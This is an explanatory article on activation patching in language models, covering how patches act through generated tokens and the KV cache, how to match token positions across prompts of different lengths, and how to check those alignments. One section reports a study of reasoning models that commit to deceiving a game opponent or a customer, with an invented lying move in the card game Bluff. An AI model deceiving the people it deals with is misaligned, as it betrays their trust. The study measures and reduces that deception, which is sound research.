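# Pitfalls of Activation Patching Across Positions in Generated Text

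## Activation patching and token-by-token generation

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal states of a neural network affect its output. An experimenter runs a language model on one input and saves some of its intermediate values, then runs the model on a second input and replaces the corresponding values with the saved ones. If the output changes, the replaced state had some causal influence on it. The technique, also known as causal tracing or interchange intervention, belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers developed it on short prompts with one-word answers. They now use it on translations, chains of reasoning and other long outputs, where several conditions that made the original experiments easy to interpret no longer hold.

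### How a model computes the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each vocabulary entry to come next. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation for the transformer, the standard design. The model first looks up a vector for each token. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and every layer has two parts: an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, usually called the MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its own output to it, so that for token position i and layer l

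h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + attention(i, l) + MLP(i, l)

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever one layer adds unless a later layer removes it. Overwriting the residual stream at some position and layer therefore overwrites everything that the layers below have contributed at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one raw score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

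An attention block has several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys across positions, converts the resulting scores into weights, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position's residual stream. Causal masking restricts the comparison to the current position and those before it. The states at the fifth token therefore don't depend on the text after it, and a patch can affect only its own position and later ones.

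Earlier states never change, so the model does not need to recompute them. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes the two phases of generation, prefill and decoding, from the standpoint of the systems that run these models. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, usually in one pass, and each layer stores the prompt tokens' keys and values in the KV cache. The last prompt position yields the probabilities for the first output token. The software picks that token, either by taking the most probable one or by sampling, and decoding begins. Each decoding step sends only the newest token through the layers. In each layer, the token's key and value are added to the cache, and its queries attend to the whole cache. The step then produces the probabilities for the next token.

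In a model built like Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers and eight key-value heads of dimension 128 per layer, the cache stores 163,840 numbers for every token. Ordinary software discards the token's other internal states, including its residual stream, so later steps can access the model's processing of earlier text only through the cache.

### One patching experiment

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a competent model completes with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and its completion is "Rome". Suppose that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits both names into the same number of pieces. The experiment then takes three runs:

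1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the experimenter saves its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place the experimenter substitutes the state saved from the clean run. Everything downstream of that place then runs as usual.

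Here the clean run is the donor and the run on the Colosseum prompt is the recipient. If the patched run outputs "Paris", the substituted state contained enough information about the landmark to change the answer.

Each patch tests a single combination of layer and token position, so the experimenter repeats the third run for every combination and colours a grid with the results. For GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers, a ten-token prompt requires 480 patched runs. The grid typically shows two bright regions, which causal masking helps to explain. In the lower layers, the information about the landmark is still at the landmark's own tokens, so a patch at the last word, "in", does nothing. In the upper layers, attention has already copied the information to the last position, so a patch at the landmark comes too late to change the output.

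Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the version above denoising and the reverse noising. Denoising copies a clean state into a corrupted run to test whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted state into a clean run to test whether the clean state it replaces is necessary for the behaviour. The two tests can give different results for the same component.

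To compare patches, the experimenter needs a number. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, in this case the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", rescaled by the two unpatched runs:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the difference is 4 in the clean run, which makes "Paris" about 55 times as probable as "Rome". In the corrupted run it is −3, which makes "Rome" about 20 times as probable as "Paris". A denoising patch raises the difference to 2.6. The score is then (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.8, and one would say that this single state restored 80 per cent of the effect of changing the landmark. A patch with no effect scores 0 and full restoration scores 1. In a noising experiment, the same formula gives 1 for a patch with no effect and falls towards 0 as the patch does more damage.

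Heimersheim and Nanda give two reasons for working with logit differences. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logit difference also roughly add up, unlike their contributions to probabilities. And a component that raises the logits of all city names equally doesn't change the difference. However, the difference rises when "Rome" becomes less likely as well as when "Paris" becomes more likely. A patch that broke the computation and left both cities with equal logits would bring the difference to 0. In the example above, it would score 3/7, or 0.43, without restoring anything. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the individual logits.

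### Where the method came from

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. The analyst wants to know how much of the outcome is due to the aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this method to gender bias in GPT-2, with a neuron or an attention head as the intermediate variable. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5 and 2.4. To measure how much of this shift passed through a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but patched the neuron, setting it to the value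 it had taken with "man". The effects were concentrated, and in the smallest standard version of GPT-2, intervening on ten of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the layers-by-positions grid familiar in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which examined where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. Their corrupted run used the same prompt but added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. They had expected strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, but the effect in the middle layers at the subject's last token was a new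 finding. Most of it came from MLP outputs, which had a peak effect of 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention.

By 2023 there were many variants of activation patching, and Zhang and Nanda showed that the choice of corruption and score could change which components looked important. Heimersheim and Nanda's 2024 guide summarizes working practice. It recommends using pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect and comparing several scores, including at least one continuous score.

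### What the classic experiment takes for granted

All of this work relies on conditions that the experimenters met mainly by choosing suitable data. The two prompts have the same length, so each position in one run corresponds to a position in the other. Vig and colleagues kept only professions that GPT-2's tokenizer leaves as a single token, which left them 169 professions in 17 sentence templates. Zhang and Nanda swapped names for others with the same number of tokens, and Meng and colleagues kept the length equal by adding noise to an unchanged prompt. One token carries the answer, so one logit difference can serve as the score. A single forward pass produces that token, so the patch acts once and cannot affect any later pass. The continuation is also fixed in advance, so the patch can change the probability of "Paris" but not the text that the model processes.

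The one-token rule had early exceptions. For some of their prompts, Vig and colleagues compared two-word endings such as "was caring" and "was screaming", using the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The experimenters had written both endings, and the model only assigned probabilities to them. Scoring a given text this way, regardless of what the model would have written, is called teacher forcing. In free generation, the patched model writes its own continuation. Sun (2025) observed in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that almost all work in mechanistic interpretability still dealt with single-token outputs.

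Suppose the clean run continues "Paris. It opened in 1889 and stands near the Seine." and the corrupted run, about the Colosseum, continues "Rome. Work on it began under the emperor Vespasian." The experimenter patches the last prompt position in the corrupted run, and the first new token changes to "Paris". The run might then continue with "It opened in 1889", as if the landmark had changed, or with "The Romans built it as an arena", as if only the city had changed.

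Positions in the two runs stop corresponding almost immediately. If each word and full stop is one token, the sixth new token is "1889" in the clean run and "began" in the corrupted run, and these have little in common besides their position. One option is to patch only where the two sequences still match. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of translation in multilingual models, does this by patching the last token of the prompt, a template token with the same role in every prompt, and judging the whole translation that follows. However, researchers cannot use this design to examine states that arise during generation.

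The score also becomes doubtful, because the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" measures only the first new token. It would be the same for the continuation about 1889 and the one about the Roman arena, though these suggest quite different accounts of what the patch did. One could score the date instead, but the corrupted continuation has no date to compare with "1889", and a different wording might put the date three tokens later or leave it out.

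Generating text takes a series of forward passes instead of one. The first eleven tokens of the clean continuation, up to "Seine", take one prefill and ten decoding steps, and the experimenter has to specify which of these the patch applies to. This is partly because patching software usually uses a hook, a piece of code that runs each time the model computes a given layer, so it runs at every step of generation. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of how well models follow instructions, reports the precaution this requires.

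The hook in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* runs on every forward pass but changes activations only during prefill. Without this restriction, it would overwrite each newly generated token's activations with the saved prompt states and corrupt the rest of the text.

Each new token also adds a column to the grid. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) extends the method to chains of reasoning by patching one token position after another, each in its own forward pass. It then pools the results, because those for single tokens are noisy. Each position took about 30 seconds on a single graphics card. At that rate, patching a 300-token reasoning trace would take about two and a half hours.

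Last, the continuation is no longer fixed, and it can vary even without a patch. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. When Akarlar resampled prompts that had gone wrong, without a patch, 10.4 per cent of the new completions were correct. A patched run that ends in the right answer therefore shows little about the patch's effect unless we know how often unpatched runs would do the same by chance.

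### Two routes from a patch to later text

When a patch at one step changes the text many steps later, its influence must have travelled somehow, and there are only two ways for it to do so. *PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on running several models efficiently, writes a decoding step as a function with two inputs and two outputs:

(next token, new cache entries) = F(latest token, existing cache)

Only the generated token and the cached keys and values pass from one step to the next. A patch at step t can change the token generated at that step, the keys and values added to the cache, or both.

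```
                    +--> token chosen at step t --------> input to step t+1
patch at step t ----+
                    +--> keys and values at step t -----> cache, open to
                         (layers above the patch)         all later steps
```

The token route is visible in the text. In the example, the patched run writes "Paris", and the model then continues from "The Colosseum is in Paris". An unpatched copy of the model given those words would be continuing the same odd sentence. Akarlar's samples show that this route alone can make two runs diverge. Before the first token is sampled, the correct and false runs of a prompt are identical, including their caches, and the measured difference between their output distributions is exactly zero. The runs then differ only in the sampled token. One step later, the distributions had separated in 23 of the 25 prompts that Akarlar analysed.

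A patch can affect later text through the key-value cache even when it does not change the next token. Suppose a patch raises the probability of "Paris" from 5 to 40 per cent while "Rome" stays at 50. A model that always takes the most probable token still writes "Rome". But the layers above the patch computed their keys and values from an altered residual stream, and those entries remain in the cache, where every later step can use them. The patch may therefore change the second sentence of the output while leaving the first intact.

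The location of a patch determines how much of its effect passes through the cache and how much through the chosen token. A patch to the residual stream after the last layer can act only through the token, because no attention block follows it and the cache stays unchanged. A patch lower down alters the keys and values of all the layers above it. If it is applied in the middle of the prompt during prefill, it also reaches later prompt positions through attention and changes many cache entries before generation begins. Some programs switch the cache off and recompute the entire sequence at each step. In that case, a patch applied only once disappears from the internal states at the next step and can affect later tokens only through the chosen token.

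The two routes soon mix. At step t+1, the model processes the token that the patch influenced, which adds its own keys and values to the cache. Five steps later, the caches of the patched and unpatched runs differ partly because of the original patch and partly because the runs have since processed different tokens. Comparing the caches does not separate these effects, so the experimenter has to hold one route fixed, for instance by forcing both runs to continue with the same text.

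## Matching positions between sequences of different lengths

Patching code identifies a state by two numbers, a layer and a token position. If the experimenter asks for position 14, the code copies the donor's state at position 14 into position 14 of the recipient. It raises no error if the donor has a person's name there and the recipient has the comma that follows the name. This mismatch can arise in the prompt, when one name takes more tokens than the name it replaces, or in the generated text, as in the two continuations about the landmarks.

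Take an invented example in which every word and full stop is one token. The recipient prompt is "Anna gave Ben the key. The key is with", and the donor prompt is the same with "Today" in front. Both runs should predict "Ben". The experimenter wants to know whether the model stores information about the date anywhere that affects the answer, and pairs the states by number:

```
position    1      2     3     4    5    6    7    8    9    10    11
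recipient   Anna   gave  Ben   the  key  .    The  key  is   with
donor       Today  Anna  gave  Ben  the  key  .    The  key  is    with
```

One extra token misaligns all ten pairs. In a low layer, a patch at position 3 replaces the state of "Ben" with the state of "gave". The layers above then process something close to "Anna gave gave the key", which no longer mentions Ben. Suppose the logit of "Ben" exceeds that of "Anna" by 4 in both unpatched runs. The patch might reduce the difference to 0, whereas copying the donor's "Ben" state from position 4 would have left it near 4. The experimenter would conclude that the model stores the date at Ben's name.

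A second false effect appears in the upper layers, where the last position holds the information the model has gathered to predict the word after "with". The patch replaces this with a state for predicting the word after "is", so the preference for "Ben" probably shrinks again. The grid has the same two bright regions as a sound experiment like the one on landmarks, so the experimenter can't detect the mistake from the grid.

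### Keeping only pairs of equal length

The simplest remedy is to discard every pair of sequences whose positions do not line up. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much data this can remove. The paper examines whether language models infer what a drug does from the ending of its name, as a person might guess that a drug ending in "-cillin" is an antibiotic. For each real drug, such as ampicillin, it uses three variants: one with a nonsense stem ("dimicillin"), one with a nonsense ending, and one with both. Copying states from the "dimicillin" run into the run with the fully nonsensical name tests what the ending contributes.

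They kept a set of four names only if all four had the same number of tokens and all four complete prompts did too. The probability of the target answer also had to be more than 0.1 higher for the real name than for the fully nonsensical one. The dataset had 653 drugs, each with a different ending. After both filters, 168 sets remained, covering 56 of the 653 endings (about 9 per cent).

The names that remain after filtering may not be typical. Tokenizers tend to split rare words into more pieces than frequent ones. Invented stems are usually split, so a real name is more likely to match its variants in length if it is also rare. In a multiple-choice task, Mo and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, relied somewhat more on endings for drugs that were rarer in its training text (a correlation of −0.21). A length filter could therefore leave a sample in which endings look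 more important than they generally are. This bias is plausible but unproven, because they also compared reliance on endings with two measures of how the tokenizer had split each name and found no significant relation in any of six combinations of model and task. The effect of the probability filter is easier to see. By a related test, 384 of the 653 drugs gave OLMo no reliable signal in the multiple-choice task, so the patching results describe names to which the model responds.

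Requiring equal lengths can also exclude whole kinds of input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) examine how models still answer correctly when a prompt is damaged. They delete words, replace words with function words, shuffle letters inside words, or insert irrelevant sentences. In pretrained models, they patch only examples with replaced words or shuffled letters, and only when the token count stayed the same. This excludes deletion, one of the two most harmful kinds of damage, and inserted sentences, the least harmful. A deleted word also leaves no position at which to look for repair. Garg and Beck report that the effects of patching lie at the damaged positions in early layers and move to undamaged positions in later layers, but for pretrained models this finding covers only damage that preserves length.

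Researchers sometimes choose a model that makes positions easier to match. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model weighs early rewards against later ones. It uses Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 partly because that model writes no reasoning before its answer, which keeps token positions within a fixed template. This is a sensible way to get clean pairs, but it excludes the models that generate the longest text, where explanation is most needed.

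Equal token totals do not guarantee that positions are paired correctly. "New York lies in" and "Paris is located in" both have four words. If each word is one token, position 2 pairs "York" with "is". Requiring the drug names to match in length separately from the prompts prevents this error outside the name, but not inside it. For example, a tokenizer could split one name into "amp" and "icillin" and another into "dimi" and "cillin". Both names have two tokens, but the second token is only the ending in "dimicillin", while in "ampicillin" it also includes a letter of the stem. An experimenter who wants to separate stems from endings has to check where each name is split as well as count its tokens.

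There is no reason to expect two different generated sentences to match word by word, even if both are twelve tokens long. Sampling continuations until two have the same length would therefore let the patching software run, but it wouldn't ensure that their positions correspond.

### Grouping tokens into labelled spans

A less wasteful approach accepts prompts of different lengths and matches their parts. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, developed it for finding circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that carry out a task. They score each connection, or edge, by attribution patching. This method estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient, so the experimenter does not have to run every patch:

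estimated effect = (donor activation − recipient activation) · gradient of the output score

Earlier automatic methods added up an edge's estimates over all token positions, which causes two errors. An edge that scores +5 at one position and −5 at another gets a total of 0. An edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions outranks an edge that scores 8 at the single position where the decision happens.

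Haklay and colleagues measured both errors in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1 per cent of the edges in the top 1 per cent of the ranking, while rankings made by the same method on different samples of the data differed by 3.9 per cent. For the second error, the figures were 17.5 and 3.6 per cent. These results are a good reason to keep positions separate, but averaging over many prompts then requires a way to match positions across prompts.

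Their solution is a schema, a fixed sequence of labelled spans that together cover every prompt. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" has the label Subject. In another prompt "Black Plague" has the same label, although it takes up more tokens. A person can write the schema, or a language model can do it. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as follows:

1. Claude receives three groups of five prompts and proposes one schema per group.
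2. It sees all fifteen prompts with the three proposals and merges them into a single schema.
3. It applies the merged schema to the sample prompts. A program checks that the spans come in the right order and that each token belongs to exactly one span. If fewer than 80 per cent of the prompts pass, the procedure starts again.
4. Claude labels the full dataset, and the experimenters drop the prompts that fail the check. They accept the result if at least 90 per cent pass.

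In one version, Claude also receives a mask that marks the tokens with the most influence on the studied model's output. In one task, the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. Claude put all four digits of the first year into one span without the mask, but separated "17" from "41" with it, as the human schema does. The right division also depends on the tokenizer. GPT-2 splits these years into two pairs of digits, but Llama 3 splits them into three digits and one. Llama-3-8B failed the task completely because the prompt ends in a two-digit token.

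Once the prompts have labels, each edge between two spans stands for all the edges between their tokens. The score of a span-level edge e is

score(e) = average over prompts of [sum of the estimated effects of the token-level edges inside e]

Suppose the edge from Subject to the last token scores 0.6 for "war". For "Black Plague", the edges from the two words score 0.5 and −0.1, which sum to 0.4. The average over the two prompts is then 0.5. Opposite scores can still cancel when summed within a span, and a long span adds more terms than a short one. Short spans are therefore safer wherever neighbouring tokens are likely to do different things.

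To measure what distinguishing positions adds, Haklay and colleagues ablated everything outside a circuit and checked how often the most probable next token matched the full model's. On the task about years, circuits that distinguish positions were as accurate as older circuits that don't, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. They were also much smaller at high accuracy on the names task and on a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. Claude's schemas did about as well as human ones when it had the mask.

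The labels are less reliable than these results suggest. A human annotator agreed with 81.5 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the task and method, but these figures come from the best of three runs. In one weaker run, only 48.1 per cent of the prompts received a valid labelling. Labellings that are valid but wrong stay in the data even after a program removes the invalid ones.

Spans must also come in the same order in every prompt. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave" and the same sentence with "John and Mary" need separate schemas and analyses. Putting both names into a single span would avoid this, but it would mix the two people the task is about. Generated answers will often break the rule, for instance when one gives the date before the place and the other gives only the place.

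A schema shows which scores to average across prompts, but not which token's state to copy to which position. The estimate for each token still needs a donor value for that token, which Haklay and colleagues obtain from counterfactual prompts with the same structure or from an average. Someone copying from "Black Plague" to "war" has at least two vectors to fit into one position. A reasonable choice is to use the last token of each span, because under causal masking, only that token can attend to the whole span.

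In Meditron3, a medical version of Qwen2.5-7B, Mo and colleagues found that patching the last token of a drug name raised the probability of the target answer by up to 0.176. The peak increase was 0.086 for the second-to-last token and 0.0035 for the first. These results support copying only the last token, which would keep the strongest effect here but lose what the second-to-last token contributes.

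### Interpolating between markers

In the temporal preference study, the prompts have fixed headings, such as TASK, CONSTRAINT and ACTION, but the dates and amounts under them take different numbers of tokens. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use the headings as anchors, along with the option labels, the reward amounts, the time values and the ends of the sequence. An anchor in one prompt corresponds to the same anchor in the other. Between anchors, the mapping stretches or compresses the text evenly. A source position p that lies between anchors a and b goes to

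p′ = a′ + (p − a) / (b − a) × (b′ − a′)

where a′ and b′ are the positions of the same two anchors in the other prompt.

Suppose that one prompt has "CONSTRAINT: within six months. ACTION", with CONSTRAINT at position 40 and ACTION at 46. The other has "CONSTRAINT: within two and a half years. ACTION", with the headings at 42 and 51. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, six steps in the first prompt cover nine in the second, so every step counts for 1.5:

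| Source token | Position | Computed position | What is there in the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| : | 41 | 43.5 | between ":" and "within" |
| within | 42 | 45 | "two" |
| six | 43 | 46.5 | between "and" and "a" |
| months | 44 | 48 | "half" |
| . | 45 | 49.5 | between "years" and "." |

The headings match, but none of the tokens between them is paired with its counterpart. Adding a third anchor at the start of the time value, which pairs "six" with "two", corrects the pairing of all the tokens before it. After that anchor, each step past "six" corresponds to two steps past "two", so "months" is paired with "a" and the full stop with "years". Pairing "months" with "years" requires another anchor at the end of the value.

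The formula assumes that meaning is spread evenly between markers, but in ordinary phrases it is not. Interpolation can support a claim about a region, such as the claim that the states in the constraint field affect the choice. It is too coarse for claims about a single token, since the peak effect in Meditron3 halved from one token of a drug name to the next. Rios-Sialer and colleagues allow sweeps in steps of five or ten tokens, which suits the method's precision. In generated text, line breaks or numbered steps could serve as markers if both runs produce them.

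Interpolation is unnecessary when the template fixes the length of every example. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studies how models pick up a rule from examples. Each example is a line of three words separated by carets, and under one rule the third word repeats the first. Every example takes six tokens, so the number of examples determines the position of every role. In Gemma 2-2B, counting from zero and including a start token, the last token of a prompt with n examples is at position 6n + 4. Patching the last token from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt therefore pairs position 64 with position 10. The third word of the last example is at position 59 in the donor and 5 in the recipient. Wessel checks that every prompt has the predicted length before using it. Patches between such positions raised Gemma's accuracy on the repetition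 rule from 17 to 88 per cent. They also move states across 54 positions, which raises a separate problem about how models encode position.

A recipient with no examples has no third word, so Wessel leaves the heads that act at the third word out of that comparison and patches only at the end of the prompt. Interpolation would have hidden this gap, because the formula returns a position even when no counterpart exists.

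### Extending the shorter continuation

None of these methods suits two free continuations of the same text, which may share no template after they diverge. Merrill and Srivastava (2026) face this problem in *The Point of No Return*, which studies deception by placing reasoning models in situations that reward misleading another player or a customer. To find where a model commits to deceiving, they fix its reasoning up to a given sentence, sample 50 continuations, and estimate the share that end in deception. A sentence counts as a commitment point if it raises this share by more than 0.3. They then take the deceptive sentence and an honest continuation from the same point, and copy the outputs of selected attention heads from the honest branch into the deceptive one.

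The branches share all earlier text, so their positions match exactly until the commitment sentence. If the honest continuation has fewer tokens than the deceptive sentence, the experimenters append further honest sentences until it has enough. They then copy the state at the j-th token of the honest continuation into the j-th position of the deceptive sentence.

One of their settings is the card game Bluff, in which a player puts down cards and may lie about their rank. An invented pair of continuations could line up like this:

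```
j           1   2  3     4     5    6      7    8     9   10   11    12
deceptive   So  I  will  play  the  seven  and  call  it  a    five  .
honest      So  I  will  play  no   cards  .    That  is  the  safe  choice
```

The first four pairs contain the same words after the same history, so their states are identical and the patch changes nothing. From the fifth pair on, the paired tokens share only their distance from the branching point. The state after a completed sentence replaces the state at "and", and the last five donor states come from a different sentence. Such a patch can test whether activity from an honest continuation makes the deceptive sentence less probable, but it cannot show which word's state was responsible. Merrill and Srivastava patch the whole sentence and sum their attribution scores over all its tokens, because their method identifies sentences rather than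 individual tokens.

The more serious problem is that a bad match and an honest donor both push up the score, which is the fall in the average probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens. A head output that belongs after a full stop will tend to make "call" less likely after "and", whatever information about honesty it contains. The patch also cannot affect the choice of the first differing word, "the", because the model predicts it from the previous position, where the two branches have the same state. The entire measured effect therefore comes from later words, after the deceptive branch has already begun.

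Their controls partly address this. Patching the selected heads lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 45.5 to 75.4 per cent in Bluff, depending on the model, and by 30.7 to 77.3 per cent in the other four settings. As a control, they patched the same heads with states from deceptive sentences in unrelated texts. These states fit the recipient no better but had a smaller effect in every model, so mismatch alone does not explain the result.

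How much faulty token pairing contributes to the effect is still unclear. The control donors came from other prompts, and the experimenters averaged ten of them to reduce noise from mismatched content. An average probably disturbs the sentence less than a single mismatched donor would, so the control may understate the damage from mismatches. Honest sentences from unrelated texts, or the original honest states in scrambled order, would make a closer comparison. Merrill and Srivastava also ran an experiment that needs no token pairs. They averaged the difference between honest and deceptive states over whole sentences and added it to the selected heads while R1-Distill Qwen-7B generated text. The share of deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0 to 51.9 per cent, a modest drop that faulty token pairing can't have caused.

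### Patching every position at once

Patching all positions at once avoids having to choose among them, but it doesn't show which positions or layers matter. If the two prompts have equal length, one can replace the entire residual stream at some layer, at every position, with the donor's. The layers above have no other input, so they compute exactly what they computed in the donor run, and the model gives the donor's output. Because of this transformer design, a normalized score would be 1 whichever layer is patched. For this reason, Rios-Sialer and colleagues patch the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice.

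The same thing can happen with fewer positions. If two prompts are identical up to position 30, their states there are identical too, so replacing the residual stream from position 31 onwards amounts to replacing all of it. Merrill and Srivastava avoid this by replacing the outputs of only 0.8 to 8.3 per cent of heads, depending on the model. At the very bottom of the network, patching the tokens that differ is enough, because their states are still little more than the word vectors, and replacing them is equivalent to editing the prompt.

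Large effects at the altered words in the first layers are weak evidence about the model. In a small ten-layer transformer, Garg and Beck found that patching a damaged position in the first layer had about twenty times the effect of patching an undamaged one. Much of this difference comes from where they put the damage. Their more informative result is that by the fourth or fifth layer, patching an undamaged position had the larger effect.

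Patching the prompt's residual stream after layer 20 guarantees a match with the donor's output only for the first new token. The patch gives the upper layers the donor's states, but layers 1 to 20 have already cached the recipient's keys and values. When the model processes the first new token to predict the second, its lower layers attend to the recipient's prompt and its upper layers to the donor's. The text may then diverge from the donor's continuation, and a researcher could mistake this for a finding about the patched layer.

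Copying one component's output at all positions is a nontrivial test because the recipient's residual stream from the lower layers stays in place. Rios-Sialer and colleagues do this for attention and MLP outputs in a separate experiment, on prompts of exactly 34 tokens. The experiment gives one score per component and layer, so the scores can rank layers but don't show which positions matter.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a different restriction in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They transfer only a selected group of features at the aligned positions inside the prompt, and do not patch the first or last token. The model predicts its answer from the last token, so any effect has to reach that token through attention.

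### Checking an alignment

A quick test is to repeat the experiment with every donor position moved one token to the left, and then one to the right. If the score hardly changes, the result doesn't support a claim about individual tokens. A sharp drop in a denoising experiment suggests that the pairing mattered. Noising results are harder to interpret, because a misplaced state can disrupt the output as much as a correctly placed corrupted one.

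A cleaner control copies the recipient's own states one position over. No information from another prompt can enter, so any effect is due to misplacement. In the example with Anna and Ben, this control would replace the state of "Ben" with that of "gave" and reproduce most of the false effect.

Shuffled donors test a different question, which depends on what the shuffling preserves. Wessel uses donors that follow the same rule with entirely different words. For the heads thought to carry the rule, these donors worked as well as matched ones in Llama 3.1-8B, with 83 per cent accuracy in both cases on the rule described above. They had 69 per cent of the matched donors' effect in Gemma 2-2B and 52 per cent in Qwen 3-4B. This supports the claim that these heads represent an abstract rule, fully in Llama and partly in the other two. The same outcome would count against a claim about a particular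 word. In the deception study, the shuffled donors keep the poor fit but remove the honesty, so a weak effect is encouraging.

A study should report how many pairs it lost and at which step. Zhang and colleagues do something similar for patch strength, listing the eligible inputs for each setting and the number that each comparison could use. In a test of gender agreement, only 24 of 42 eligible inputs met all three of their matching criteria, so they treat that comparison as descriptive. A study of alignment could separately count the pairs lost to total length, to word boundaries and to filters on the model's behaviour. Haklay and colleagues also evaluate all their methods on the prompts that received a valid labelling in every run, so that dropping difficult prompts can't improve a method's results.

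Researchers can also compare the retained pairs with the discarded ones on a measure that needs no patching. In the drug study, Mo and colleagues have such a measure for all 653 names, because they calculate reliance on endings from output probabilities alone. Comparing the drugs in the 168 aligned sets with the rest would show whether the length filter favoured names whose endings the model relies on.

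## Moving a hidden state to a different position

Some experiments deliberately copy a state to a token that is not its counterpart, so the mismatch is not itself an error. For example, a model may solve arithmetic problems when it reasons in writing but mostly fail when the prompt asks for only the number. To find out what the written reasoning contributes, an experimenter can copy one state from the middle of it into the last token of the prompt that asks for only the number, then let the model continue from there. Repeating this for every reasoning token, with the same destination each time, is called many-to-one patching. But the model computed each state for a particular place in a particular text, so the copy includes more than the information the experimenter is looking for.

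### What the copy contains

Suppose the reasoning begins "Omar had 12 pens. He gave away 5, so", and the experimenter copies the state at "gave" to the last token of the direct prompt. The state may contain the information the experiment is meant to study, such as the need to subtract. It also contains information that attention has gathered from the question and the first sentence, some information about the token's position, and a prediction of the next word, "away". The model uses the state at the last token of the prompt to choose the first word of its answer, so the answer may begin with "away".

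If the patch comes after the last layer, the first token of the answer must be the one the donor run would have produced next. Patches at lower layers can have nearly the same effect. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studies how language models predict sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a visible symbol at each step. Overwriting the residual stream only at the position from which the model predicts almost completely replaced its prediction with the donor's.

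The mixture also changes from layer to layer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patches every text token at every layer in a model that reads images and answers with a letter. Up to layer 19, the token that names a shape holds the request. Around layer 20, the same token holds a pointer, which later attention heads resolve into an answer. From layer 23 to layer 29, the pointer appears at a colon later in the text. From layer 30, a patch at the colon transfers the donor's answer letter itself. Patching the colon at layer 24 or layer 32 could therefore change the answer, but only the patch at layer 24 would provide evidence of how the model finds it.

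### Position in models with rotary embeddings

Most recent open models use rotary position embedding (RoPE). When an attention head computes a query or a key, it splits the vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Write R(p) for the rotation at position p. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, give the attention score as

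(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = q · R(n − m)k

The two positions enter only through their difference. RoPE leaves the residual stream itself unrotated.

Suppose one pair of numbers turns by 10 degrees per position, and the query and key are identical before rotation. The experimenter moves a state from position 40 to position 10, and a token at position 12 attends to it. The query turns by 120 degrees and the key should turn by 100, which leaves 20 degrees between them. The pair therefore contributes cos 20°, or 0.94 of its maximum.

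A patch to the residual stream needs no correction for the change in position, because the layers above compute a new key from the copied vector and rotate that key for the new position. Patches to the outputs of attention heads and MLPs need no correction either, since those outputs enter the residual stream without rotation. Wessel's patches from position 64 to position 10, for example, needed none.

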